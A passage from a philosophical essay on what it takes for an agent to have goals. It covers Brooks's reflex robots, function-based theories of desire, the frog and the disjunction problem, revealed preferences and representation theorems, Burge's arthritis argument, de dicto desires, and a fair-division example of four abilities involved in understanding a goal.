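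Suppose, however, that the program does want its queen out early. Then the explicit version of the representation requirement is false, and so is the adequacy version, which also demands a guiding state with the right content. The capacity version could still be true, because the program already represents the queen and the squares it can stand on, and with a counter for the number of moves played it could represent the queen's being out by move six. So the example shows at most that an agent can hold a goal that it could represent but doesn't.

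### Robots without a model of the world

Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed building robots from layers of simple reflexes, with no central part that models the world and makes plans. *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?* (Müller 2007) describes one such robot, Allen. Its bottom layer kept it from hitting things by treating every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, the next layer made it wander, and a third made it explore distant places. Someone watching Allen cross a room would probably say that it was trying to reach the far side without bumping into anything. Brooks said that such goal-directed behaviour emerges from the interaction of simpler behaviours that are not goal-directed. He claimed that because "the world is its own best model", intelligent behaviour requires no explicit representation of the world or of the system's own intentions.

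Brooks did not hold to this consistently. He allowed for partial models of the world, and another of his robots, Toto, built a kind of map as it wandered and kept track of its own place on it. Müller concludes that what Brooks really gave up was central control. Müller also makes a more radical point about the older programs that Brooks was attacking.

Those programs contained symbols that their programmers labelled "goal" and "plan". In a typical design, the program searches a library of plans for one that might satisfy a goal, activates it, and is then said to have an *intention*. Müller says we should report only that something we call a plan now has a property we call being activated. He compares the symbols to the Weather Rock at an Australian club, which hangs beside a sign explaining that if the rock is wet, it is raining, and if it is swinging, it is windy. The rock carries information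 about the weather, and the sign lets club members use it as a sort of instrument, but the rock doesn't represent the weather *to itself*. On this view, a symbol labelled "goal" represents a goal to the programmer, and the program would run just as well if the label were "banana". The view also implies that Brooks's robots contain no less representation than the programs they were supposed to replace.

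So pointing to a line of code can't establish that a program represents its goals. Whether studying the insides of a trained network could establish it is a separate question. But the argument doesn't show that the symbol does nothing. Something in the older program selects one plan over another, and if an engineer changes it, the program will pursue something else. Allen had no such thing to change. Müller reports that robots of Brooks's kind are difficult to give new tasks and fail when they have to combine sensor readings over time in any complicated way. Commercial robots therefore seldom use the design except in their lowest layer. These practical drawbacks don't prove that Allen had no goals, but they do suggest that a separate state for the goal is what allows a system to keep its skills while changing what it uses them for.

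### What a state is supposed to bring about

Müller grants that a state might represent something in its own right, and not just to an onlooker, if it has the natural function of doing so. Ruth Millikan (1984) and David Papineau (1987) based their theories of desire on functions. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so pumping is the heart's function. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is why we can say that something is wrong with it.

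When an animal's body is short of water, its brain enters a state that sets it searching and ends when it drinks. The animal has this state because the same state led its ancestors to drink, and those that drank survived. The state's function is therefore to bring about drinking, and on Millikan's and Papineau's view this function makes it a desire to drink. The animal needs no concept of water or of drinking. It also doesn't need to succeed, since a state can fail to perform its function, just as a heart can. The function gives the desire a content, so the desire is fulfilled only if the animal drinks.

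The theory also handles the tennis player. His belief that he is about to double fault causes a double fault, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, that is not the purpose of such a belief. Similarly, nobody stutters because stuttering helped their ancestors. Novel desires, such as wanting a two-ton diamond, never benefited anyone's ancestors. Millikan accounts for them by arguing that a thing can inherit a function from whatever produced it. A chameleon may turn a colour that no chameleon has been before, but that colour still has the function of matching the branch the animal is sitting on, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the skin to the background.

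It is less clear where a desire's function ends. An animal's craving for sugar is supposed to make it eat sugar, which is supposed to keep it alive so that it can breed. If a desire were for everything it is supposed to bring about, all evolved desires would be desires for offspring, even those of a couple using contraception. The obvious remedy is to count only the effects that distinguish one desire's function from another's. For example, hunger and thirst both help an animal survive, but only hunger is supposed to get it food.

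On this theory a desire is still a state inside the animal that stands for something. Millikan and Papineau disagree with Fodor about what gives the state its content, and they require less of the creature that has it, but the thirsty animal still meets both the capacity version and the explicit version of the requirement. Chandler goes further and allows goals that no inner state stands for. His example is a predatory fungus that catches roundworms. When a worm rubs against the fungus, something inside the fungus registers the contact, and the fungus forms a small loop that strangles the worm. The fungus has a state that registers the worm but no further state that corresponds to wanting it dead. Chandler says the fungus still wants to kill the worm. By his definition, an organism tacitly desires an outcome if it has a trait whose function is to bring that outcome about, and has no separate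 state whose function is to trigger the trait at the right time. If it has such a state, the desire is explicit.

This definition usefully excludes the planets, since nothing about a planet's orbit is there because of what it achieves. But it includes far too much. The heart's function is to circulate blood, so anyone with a heart would tacitly desire that his blood circulate. One function of the gut is to absorb vitamin C, so the sailor with scurvy would tacitly desire to absorb a vitamin he has never heard of. The distinction between what an organism needs and what it wants would largely disappear. Chandler could restrict the definition to behaviour, but blinking is behaviour whose function is to keep the eye moist, and it is strange to say that someone who blinks wants a moist eye. Likewise, "the fungus wants to kill the worm" may only be a vivid way of saying what the loop is for.

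### The frog and the fly

Even when an agent has an inner state, the state's function may not settle what it is about. A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it. In the ponds where frogs evolved, most such things were flies, and most were food. The state's function may therefore not settle whether the frog wants a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. If an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog and it swallows the pellet, whether it got what it wanted depends on which of these it wanted.

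| If the frog wants | and it catches a fly | and it catches an edible beetle | and it catches a lead pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | fulfilled | unfulfilled | unfulfilled |
| food | fulfilled | fulfilled | unfulfilled |
| a small dark moving thing | fulfilled | fulfilled | fulfilled |

Natural selection doesn't seem to determine what the frog's state is about, because the frog's ancestors survived by catching things that were small, dark, edible and flies, all at once. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because the state could equally be about flies *or* pellets, in which case the frog makes no mistake when it snaps at a pellet.

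Under Millikan's test, which Chandler quotes from her later work, the content of such a state is the feature whose absence will "guarantee failure for its users". If we replace the flies with nutritious beetles, the frog does just as well, so the state isn't about flies. If the prey is pale but the frog happens to catch it anyway, the frog is still fed, so the state isn't about darkness. But if the prey has no nourishment, the frog starves however much it catches, so by this test the frog wants food.

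The test depends on what the frog's stomach needs, but Karen Neander, also a defender of functions, looked at what the frog's visual system does and concluded that the state is about something small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes or brain and does what a healthy frog does. Both answers appeal to the frog's evolutionary history, and it is hard to see what fact about that history could decide between them. Müller suspects that a biological function is only one of several functions we could pick out, and that none of them is *the* function of the state.

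Philosophers of mind disagree about how badly this reflects on the whole approach. *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, a post on a philosophy blog, reported that three philosophers with ties to Rutgers University thought it was accepted wisdom there that nobody had properly solved the disjunction problem. The post nonetheless credited Dretske, Millikan and Fodor with important progress. Frances Egan, replying to the post, doubted that this was accepted wisdom, but she maintained that neither information-based nor function-based theories pick out contents as fine-grained and determinate as we usually take the contents of thoughts to be.

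Egan's objection is serious if the theory is about people. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta but did not want to marry his mother, and what his ancestors gained from marrying cannot distinguish the two desires. The objection is less serious for frogs, because a frog's goal may be too indefinite to settle whether it wants a fly or food, just as nothing in the thermostat made its state about rooms rather than water tanks. If so, we should not say without qualification that frogs want flies.

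### Reading goals off choices

Economists often avoid these questions by identifying what people want with a pattern in their choices, known as their *revealed preferences*. A mathematical result in decision theory, called a *representation theorem*, seems to justify this. Here "representation" means a numerical description of an agent's preferences, not an inner state. In the same way, one can describe the order of runners in a race by their times.

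The theorem starts with constraints on preferences. One is that an agent who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z, and there are others that are more technical. If an agent's preferences satisfy all of them, then there are a probability function P and a utility function U such that the agent prefers one act to another exactly when it has the higher expected utility. The expected utility of an act is

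EU(act) = sum over all states w of P(w) × U(the act's outcome in w).

In Leonard Savage's version of the theorem, only one probability function fits the agent's preferences. Only one utility function fits them too, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, just as the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales differ only in their zero and unit. If preferences are dispositions to choose, it looks as though we can use an agent's choices alone to work out what it believes and how much it wants things, without looking inside it.

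Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that the theorem proves only that one *can represent* the agent as maximising expected utility. They point out that one can also represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. In another example, Sherlock Holmes's preferences satisfy the theorem's constraints and fit his beliefs and values. If his beliefs and values were replaced with Moriarty's but his preferences stayed the same, the theorem would still assign him the same P and U, although these would no longer describe what he believes or values.

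Someone who thinks beliefs and desires are nothing more than preferences will say that the second Holmes is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg reply that beliefs and desires are connected with many things besides preferences, including perception, memory, anger and fear. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would rather leave the room than brush one off their desk. If we looked only at their preferences, we might conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous.

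There is also evidence that people do not maximise expected utility at all. Meacham and Weisberg mention shoppers who will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but won't do so to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. They also cite experiments in which Kahneman and Tversky used problems of a type invented by Maurice Allais. In one well-known version, people choose between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of five million, an 89 per cent chance of one million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. They then choose between an 11 per cent chance of one million and a 10 per cent chance of five million, and many of the same people take the five. If we give getting nothing a utility of 0, the first choice implies that

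U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(5 million) + 0.89 × U(1 million), so 0.11 × U(1 million) > 0.10 × U(5 million).

The second choice implies the opposite, that 0.10 × U(5 million) > 0.11 × U(1 million). No utility function over amounts of money fits both choices, so we can't learn what these people want by applying a theorem to such preferences, even though they obviously want money.

One can always save the theory by counting every whim and temptation as part of a person's utility. On that account, the shopper gets a thrill from saving a fifth of the price, and the dieter who eats the cake is maximising utility. Meacham and Weisberg think this makes the theory uninteresting. "Utility" then means whatever is left of preference once belief is taken out, and no longer measures what the dieter values.

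Even what is left is not well defined, because belief can be removed in more than one way. Suppose that Rosa and Carla each have a market stall and must choose what to stock. It will either rain (state w1) or stay dry (state w2). Umbrellas (act a) bring in 4 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, while sun hats (act b) bring in 1 if it rains and 2 if it doesn't. Rosa thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely, and money is worth the same to her in either. Carla thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but money is worth only half as much to her when it rains.

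| | Weight on rain (w1) | Weight on dry (w2) | Expected utility of umbrellas (a) | Expected utility of hats (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 × 4 + 1/2 × 0 = 2 | 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.5 |
| Carla | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 0 = 4/3 | 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1 |

Both women stock umbrellas. Carla thinks rain is more likely than Rosa does, but she cares less about money when it rains, and these differences offset each other exactly. Her expected utility for any stock is two thirds of Rosa's, so they rank every possible stock in the same order. So no one could tell from their choices of stock that they differ in what they believe and what they care about.

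Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses this duality between beliefs and utilities, which she attributes to Abram Demski, to argue that an agent's values do not separate cleanly from its intelligence. Her general recipe is to pick some of the states, double their weights, rescale all the weights to add up to 1, and halve the utilities in the chosen states. This works only if utility can depend on the state as well as on the outcome. As long as Carla sells only umbrellas and hats, one could suppose that she has odd tastes in money, so that takings of 4 and takings of 2 are both worth 2 to her, and takings of 1 are worth a half. But if she can also stock sunglasses, which bring in 4 when it is dry, those takings are worth 4 to her, while the same takings from umbrellas are worth only 2. No utility function that depends only on takings can give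 both figures.

This is how Savage arrives at a single probability function. His representation gives each outcome the same utility in every state, which rules Carla out. We could include her by treating "4 on a wet day" and "4 on a dry day" as different outcomes, but then no outcome would occur in more than one state, and we could no longer separate her beliefs from her utilities. Meacham and Weisberg note that how much people like us value something probably depends on the state of the world. Most people, for example, would value winning a holiday more if they were going to be well enough to enjoy it.

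Other evidence could still tell the two women apart. A dry day should surprise Carla more than Rosa, and if both have seen the same weather records, one of the women has probably misread them. Dennett and anyone who defines desires by their functions can take account of such facts, but someone who thinks that goals are only patterns in choices cannot. That person has to say either that Rosa and Carla want exactly the same things, or that there is no fact about how much each woman cares about money on a wet day.

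## How well an agent must understand what it wants

Even if an agent has to represent what it wants, it doesn't seem to need a detailed understanding of it. Few people who want a pension could explain how one works.

Most discussions start from the seemingly obvious principle that an agent can want something only if it has the concepts that make up the content of that desire. On this principle, somebody with no concept of a pension cannot want one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) describes a closely related rule, the "conceptual constraint", that we should report what a person thinks using only concepts he has. The rule rests on the ideas that a report of what someone believes or wants should be faithful to how he sees the world, and that how he sees the world depends on his concepts. If a man believes that his car is in the driveway, a physicist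 could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that description would not be a report of the man's belief.

How much the principle demands depends on what it takes to possess a concept. If it takes only the ability to tell voles from other things and respond suitably to voles, an owl has the concept of a vole. Gareth Evans proposed a stricter requirement, the "generality constraint", under which someone who can think that Ann is tall and that Ben is angry must also be able to think that Ann is angry and that Ben is tall. John McDowell ties concepts to the ability to justify one's judgements. If giving justifications requires language, no animal or infant has any concepts.

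Demanding theories of this kind seem to require too much of anyone who merely believes or wants something. *A puzzle about concept possession* (2005) tries to solve this problem by proposing that "she has the concept of an F" is ambiguous. In a weak sense, it means little more than that she can think about Fs, which is all that wanting an F requires. In a strong sense, it means that she has an adequate conception of Fs, or knows what Fs are.

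A ten-year-old who wants to be a barrister like her aunt has the concept in the weak sense. She may wrongly imagine that barristers spend most of the day raising objections in court, but she still wants to be a barrister, and if she ends up as a court usher she will not have got what she wanted. A parrot that can say "barrister" lacks the concept even in this sense, because it cannot think about barristers, and so did the girl before she had heard of them. The capacity version of the representation requirement needs only the weak sense, while the adequacy version, which requires the agent to be able to tell fulfilment from failure, comes close to needing the strong one.

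### Representing without concepts

Some philosophers think that even the weak sense requires too much, because a creature can represent things of which it has no concept. *Concept Possession Isn't Good Enough*, a blog post from 2015, describes the writer's infant daughter, who sees a blue ball, crawls towards it and grasps it. She arguably has neither the concept of blue nor that of a ball. If so, her visual experience has *nonconceptual content*, meaning that it represents the ball in a way we can describe only with concepts she lacks.

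Renée Baillargeon showed infants a screen swinging back and forth through 180 degrees until they got bored with it. She then put an object behind the screen, and their interest revived when the screen seemed to pass through the object's location. They evidently expected the object to still be there and to stop the screen. Elizabeth Spelke takes results like this to show that infants have a simple concept of an object, but she also thinks the expectations come from a specialised system for dividing up what infants see. If infants cannot use that system's output in thinking about anything else, their representation of the object fails the generality constraint, and anyone who accepts that constraint should call it nonconceptual.

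Christopher Peacocke suggested describing what a person sees by the ways of filling the space around her that would make her experience correct. For each point she can distinguish, the description includes whether there is a surface there and, if so, its orientation, colour, brightness and so on. This description can be correct even if she has no concept of orientation. Peacocke had to add to it because a square standing on one corner can look like a tilted square or an upright diamond, although the same points are filled in the same way. He suggested that the difference is whether she perceives it as symmetrical about lines through the midpoints of its sides or about lines through its corners. She can do that without a concept of symmetry.

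All of this concerns perception, whereas belief and desire are philosophers' usual examples of states with conceptual content. To explain how the girl can be after the ball without a concept of one, one can say either that some desires have nonconceptual content or that she has a goal but not, strictly speaking, a desire. Both answers are compatible with the capacity version, which requires a representation of the ball but not a concept of one. But with only a nonconceptual representation, she probably can't have goals that go far beyond what she can perceive. She can be after the ball in front of her, but it is hard to see how she could be after a ball for her birthday.

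The blog post also distinguishes having a concept from using it. A person needs an address to open a German bank account, but we can't tell from the address what is in the account. Similarly, an agent might need certain concepts to have a desire, even if it doesn't use them in having that desire. This is roughly how the capacity version differs from the explicit version, and why the woman who keeps an arm's length from other people meets only the capacity version.

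### Content that outruns understanding

The barrister's niece wants something that she only half understands. In 1975 Hilary Putnam offered an explanation of how that is possible. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O, though it looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth and his exact double on Twin Earth could not have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that the man's word "water" still referred to H2O and his double's to XYZ.

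Putnam's example was about words, but *Must Psychology Be Individualistic* explains that Tyler Burge and others applied it to beliefs and desires. If the man on Earth wants a glass of water and somebody hands him a glass of XYZ, he has not got what he wanted, though he will drink it and go away content. His double, given the same glass, would have got what he wanted.

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that other people can make the same kind of difference. His argument has three steps.

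1. A man has many true beliefs about arthritis. He knows that he has had it for years, that it stiffens the joints, and that it is worse in his wrists than in his ankles. He also fears that it has now spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, as any dictionary would have told him. He is surprised, accepts the correction, and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
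2. Now imagine that the man's whole life up to that conversation had been physically the same, with the same aches, the same brain states and the same words on his lips, but that doctors and dictionaries used "arthritis" for certain other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that second situation the man has no beliefs about arthritis, since nobody around him uses the word to mean arthritis and he could not have picked up the notion anywhere else. So what he thinks differs between the two situations, though nothing inside him does.

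This extends to goals. Suppose the patient wants his arthritis to stay out of his thigh. As things are, he is certain to get what he wants, because arthritis cannot occur in a thigh. In the imagined community, the same man, with the same thing going on in his head, wants something he has already failed to get.

Putnam summed up his view by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Burge's collected essays, *Foundations of Mind*, Burge thought this misleading because it suggests that the two men on Earth and Twin Earth have the same thoughts and only live among different liquids. Burge held that their thoughts differ too. The thoughts are in their heads, but we can't say which thoughts they are without mentioning something outside their heads.

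Many philosophers rejected this view at first, but according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, few still denied it by the early twenty-first century. McKinsey objects in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'* that the argument does not come close to showing what both sides have taken it to show. A sceptic might say, for example, that the patient was only ever thinking of *the disease that doctors call "arthritis"*, and that this thought is the same in both communities. The patient's readiness to accept correction fits that suggestion as well as Burge's. But even then, what would fulfil the patient's desire depends on facts about medical usage that he doesn't know.

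Patients like this one are also a problem for anyone who defines a concept by the conditions for possessing it. Verdejo and de Donato Rodríguez (2015), in *Partial Understanding and Concept Possession*, present a dilemma: the conditions either cover people who partly misunderstand the concept or they do not. If they do not, the patient cannot have been worrying about arthritis, although everyone in the surgery thought he was. If they do, it is hard to see how they could distinguish the concept of arthritis from the one in the imagined community, since the patient is the same in both communities.

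If Burge and Putnam are even roughly right, the adequacy version is too strict when it requires agents to tell fulfilment from failure unaided. Most people cannot tell gold from good imitations, or a sound pension from a bad one, yet they still want gold and pensions. The obvious amendment is to let agents consult experts. The patient can find out whether he has got what he wants by seeing a doctor, and the ruby collector can do so by seeing a gemmologist. Each must still be willing to be corrected and have some idea of whom to believe.

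An agent with nobody to ask is in a worse position. A castaway brought up by no one, for example, might take to a certain red berry and want more of it. Burge's explanation does not apply to him, because he has no community whose usage could settle what he is thinking about. Putnam's still might, since he has been eating berries of a particular species, and a lookalike from another species might then not be what he wants. But those berries are also red, sweet and round, and it isn't clear what makes the species rather than the sweetness the object of his desire. The frog's case raises the same problem. The less a solitary agent can distinguish for itself, the less definite its goals are likely to be. If the castaway's goal is definite and he is wrong about which berries fulfil it, he will have to discover this himself by planting, tasting and comparing them.

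### Goals held by description

A widower is replanting the garden, and he wants it to be whatever his wife would have wanted. He doesn't know whether that means roses or cabbages, but he still has a goal, and he can try to find out by reading her notebooks.

Philosophers say that he wants what she would have wanted *de dicto*, meaning under that description. If he had simply loved roses, and roses happened to be what she would have chosen, he would have wanted what she would have wanted only *de re*, meaning that he wanted the thing that fits the description without thinking of it that way. The two desires lead to different actions once he learns something new. If the notebooks are full of cabbages, he buys cabbage seed if his desire is *de dicto*, but goes on planting roses if he simply loves them.

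The best-known argument about goals of this kind concerns the desire to do whatever is right. Michael Smith begins from the fact that when a good person changes her mind about what is right, her motivation reliably changes too. If someone persuades her that she ought to give more to charity, she will start wanting to. Externalists hold that a moral judgement does not motivate anyone by itself. Smith thinks they can explain the reliable change only by giving good people a standing desire to do what is right as such (a de dicto desire). But then, as a review of Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's work in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service explains, a good person would have to act morally from that desire alone, whereas good people care about their friends and about people in need, and not merely about a property that helping them has. Smith calls the desire for rightness as such a fetish. He had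 already argued in a symposium, *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), that a separate desire to do what is desirable would explain little. One would have to connect it with a further judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and then ask why *that* judgement should move anybody.

Lillehammer, in *Smith on moral fetishism*, replies to Smith by denying that caring about what is right de dicto is a fetish and that caring de re is always better. A nurse at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for a rude patient but still treat him gently because it is right. Lillehammer also argues that externalists can explain why good people's motives change without making the de dicto desire basic. Carbonell adds that a de dicto desire can work alongside de re ones, so that someone can love her friends and also want to do right by them. Her argument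 relies partly on the view that an act's being right is a reason to do it over and above whatever makes it right, which not everyone accepts. Field (2022), in *At least you tried*, goes further and argues that trying to do the right thing, under that description, is sometimes just as good a motive even when the person gets it wrong. Bosco (2025), in *Is De Dicto motivation manifestly a no-go?*, also challenges Smith, while Grant (2023), in *Wanting to Do What's Right*, traces the opposite opinion, that wanting to do right as such is always praiseworthy, to philosophers inspired by Kant.

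Smith's critics seem to be right, since nothing prevents a person from having both kinds of desire. But even if Smith's complaint were correct, it would show only that the goal of doing whatever is right is not admirable. He does not deny that people can have this goal, and someone can have it while knowing very little about what is right.

But she cannot have it without the concept of rightness. A description replaces one set of concepts with another, and the replacements are often harder to acquire. The widower would need only the concept of a rose to want roses, but to want whatever his wife would have wanted, he needs the concepts of a person and of wanting, and some grasp of how things would have gone if she had lived. Wanting what somebody intends likewise requires the concept of an intention. So agents who lack particular pieces of knowledge can hold goals by description, but only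 if they have sophisticated concepts, which an owl lacks.

*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* points to a possible exception. The linguist Janet Fodor noticed that sentences about desire have a third reading besides the usual two. "Sam wants a coat like Bill's" can be true even if Sam has no particular coat in mind and has never heard of Bill. He wants any long green coat with a hood, and Bill's happens to be one. On this reading, a child who wants to cheer up somebody sad may want to do something right without having the concept of rightness. But "right" is our description of the child's goal, not hers, so she needs only the concepts of cheering someone up and of being sad.

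### Desires narrower than their descriptions

The patient's desire depends on facts that he has never learned. A desire can also be more particular than the words in which its owner expresses it. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, attack the assumption that if someone wants p, she has a desire that is satisfied whenever p is true and only then. Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She stays where she is. They argue as follows:

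1. If someone has a desire that is satisfied exactly when p is true, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring about p.
2. Millie wants to drink milk.
3. Millie isn't disposed to drink the spoiled milk, although she believes that she can get no other.
4. So Millie wants to drink milk, but she has no desire that is satisfied exactly when she drinks milk.

Her desire is satisfied only if she drinks milk in certain ways. It might be satisfied, say, exactly when she drinks fresh milk.

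One objection to the second step is that Millie was speaking loosely and really wants only *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with Brigitte, who lives just outside Paris and tells people at a party in London that she lives in Paris. If pressed, Brigitte would have to take this back, but Millie would not have to take back "I want to drink milk". She is more like Yannick, who lives in the Marais and says he lives in Paris, which is true but less specific than it could be.

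The third step faces a different objection. Portia is disposed to buy a Porsche but doesn't because she would go bankrupt. Perhaps Millie is likewise disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her desire not to be sick stops her. Grant and Phillips-Brown reply that Portia sees something in the Porsche, whereas the spoiled milk has nothing that Millie likes about milk. They also give an example in which no other desire could be getting in the way. Trina wants a tree planted today to hide her neighbour's full-size plastic copy of Michelangelo's *David*, but the only trees she can get are bonsais. She has nothing against having a bonsai in the garden and wouldn't mind either way if someone offered to plant one, but she isn't disposed to have it done.

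Trina wants the tree as a means of hiding the statue, and a desire for a means naturally lapses when the means won't work. The argument probably applies to final goals too. A mother may want her son to be happy for its own sake, yet see nothing desirable in his being kept happy by a drug, even if he can't be happy any other way.

Millie is a counterexample to the usual definition of desire as a disposition to do what one believes will work. Grant and Phillips-Brown name Stalnaker among those who link wanting and acting in this way. They keep the more modest claim that people are disposed to *satisfy* their desires. To predict what Millie will do, one must therefore know which milk would satisfy her, as well as that she wants milk and what she believes about the refrigerator.

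Millie may not have to represent all these conditions in advance. Grant and Phillips-Brown leave open whether the narrower condition is part of the content of her desire or comes in somewhere else. It may depend only on her disgust at the smell of sour milk. If so, no state that guides her represents that part of what would fulfil her desire, and the explicit version is too strong for that part. The case doesn't count against the capacity version, since Millie can think about whether milk is fresh.

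### Values beyond present understanding

In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) thinks that someone could have a value she cannot yet understand. He compares people with chimpanzees, which lack the mental equipment to understand human ambitions, philosophies or friendships. He suspects that beings with much greater capacities than ours would likewise have concerns we cannot appreciate, but claims that some of their values may already be ours.

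Bostrom's claim relies on David Lewis's theory of value, from *Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis, 1999). Roughly, values are what we are disposed to value. More precisely, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Bostrom explains these conditions as perfect acquaintance with the thing and the clearest possible thinking about it, and he takes valuing something to be wanting to want it. Suppose that beings with better brains enjoy an art form that no human can follow. If you would want to want it under these conditions, then on this theory it is a value for you now.

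This may be a good theory of what is valuable to someone, but it does not describe a goal she has. A sugar lump in a dry bowl is soluble but has not dissolved. Similarly, a woman may be disposed to value an art form she has never encountered, but she does not have that value yet. A value, in the sense used here, is a lasting final goal or a standard for ranking outcomes, and she is not now directed at bringing the art form about, nor does she rank anything by it. So Bostrom's example gives no reason to abandon the representation requirement.

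The ideal conditions are also hard to specify for a creature that is far from meeting them. A chimpanzee that knew philosophy perfectly and thought as clearly as possible would be so different from an ordinary one that we might learn nothing from its wishes about the animal we started with. Lewis lists "What conditions are 'ideal'?" and "Who are 'we'?" among the questions his theory must answer. Bostrom discusses a similar worry about people. He thinks someone can gain a good deal of intelligence and memory and remain the same person, much as she can when she gets an education, but that some changes might be too great for that.

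A person can already hold a goal by description. She can want to discover whatever she would value if she understood more, and to be able to have it. Bostrom's practical proposal, that people should explore ways of living currently closed to them, amounts to a goal of this kind. He notes that the barrier need not be one of language. Our sentences might be able to express every concept enhanced beings have, and we might fail to understand their concerns only in the way we fail to visualise a sphere in 200 dimensions. We can define such a sphere, and mathematicians can prove theorems about it, so we have the concept at least in the weak sense and lack something else.

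L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes the same difficulty in ordinary life. Paul argues that nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own until she has one, and that having one may also change what she cares about. On the usual theory of rational choice, a woman should compare how much she would value each outcome. Paul says that if she cannot know this for one of them, she cannot choose rationally by imagining what it would be like for her.

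Richard Pettigrew replied that she can treat her ignorance of her own future utilities like any other ignorance. Suppose that a childless life is worth 60 to Ada, and that she has good evidence about people like her who had children. Three quarters of them have lives worth 80 by their own lights, and one quarter have lives worth 20. Then the expected utility of having a child is

3/4 × 80 + 1/4 × 20 = 65,

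which is more than 60, so she should have one. Ada never has to imagine what it would be like. To deal with the fact that her preferences may change as well, Pettigrew proposed in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that she should give some weight to the utilities of her past, present and future selves. He admits that it is hard to say how much weight each should get.

Paul objects that someone who decides this way relies on statistics about other people when she should decide from her own point of view. Ada does rely on such statistics, and some people would hate to make this kind of decision that way, but doing so is not obviously irrational. She is ranking outcomes by *how good they will turn out to be for me*, which is again a description, and one she understands perfectly well. However, Pettigrew's method depends on reports from people who have already had the experience, so it cannot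 help with Bostrom's art form, which nobody has yet enjoyed.

### Four abilities and a fair division

"Understanding what one wants" covers several abilities, and an agent can have some of them without the others. Suppose Hana has to divide a piano, a boat and a clock that her aunt left to Leo and Mia, and she wants to do it fairly. Leo and Mia each spread 100 points over the three objects to show how much they want each one. Leo gives the piano 60, the boat 30 and the clock 10. Mia gives the piano 40, the boat 20 and the clock 40.

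The first ability is to *refer* to the goal, which means being able to think about fair division at all. The capacity version requires only this ability. Hana has it because she learned the word "fair" in the usual way. Even if she had no ideas of her own about fairness, she could aim at whatever her aunt would have called fair, as long as she had the concept of what a person would call something.

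The second is to *recognise* a fair division. Suppose she counts a division as fair if each of them gets at least half of the total by his or her own reckoning. There are eight ways to divide three objects between two people, and the table shows four of them.

| Leo gets | Mia gets | Leo's points | Mia's points | Fair by Hana's test? | Smaller share | Difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
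| piano | boat, clock | 60 | 60 | yes | 60 | 0 | 120 |
| boat, clock | piano | 40 | 40 | no | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| piano, boat | clock | 90 | 40 | no | 40 | 50 | 130 |
| piano, clock | boat | 70 | 20 | no | 20 | 50 | 90 |

Only the first division in the table passes Hana's test, and the four left out of the table all fail it. So if her test is good, Hana can tell fulfilment from failure, as the adequacy version requires. But the test may not be good. If Mia nursed the aunt for ten years while Leo went sailing, many people would say that an equal division isn't fair, and Hana's test doesn't take this into account. The test is also useless if Leo has lied about his points.

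The third ability is to *rank* the options. Suppose the first division turns out to be impossible, perhaps because the piano belongs to a neighbour who will lend it only to Leo and Mia together. Hana can tell from her test that the remaining divisions are all unfair, but not which is least unfair. If she goes by the smaller share, the second and third divisions tie at 40. If she goes by the difference between the shares, the second is better, and if she goes by the total, the third is. Going by the total would even put the third division above the one she recognised as fair. Ranking these options therefore requires Hana to know more about what she wants than recognising a fair division did.

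The fourth is to *plan* for it. Suppose Leo and Mia have not written down any points. Hana might use the old rule that one person makes two piles and the other chooses. If Leo makes the piles as equal as he can, he will put the piano in one and the boat and clock in the other. Mia will take the boat and clock, which gives the fair division. But if Mia makes the piles, she has two equally good ways to do it, and one puts the clock alone against the piano and boat. Leo then takes the piano and boat, and Mia is left with 40. The chooser always gets at least half, but the person who makes the piles is sure of half only if the piles can be made equal. To use the rule well, Hana has to predict what both of them will do.

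Hana might also follow the rule, let Leo make the piles, and get a fair result that she can't recognise as fair because she never learns the points. So planning does not always require recognition. If the problem is small, an agent that can recognise a good result can also find one without planning. With three objects and a list of points, Hana can go through all eight divisions and stop at one that passes her test. With thirty objects, there would be more than a billion divisions to go through.

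## What animals and infants can want, and what that implies for harming them

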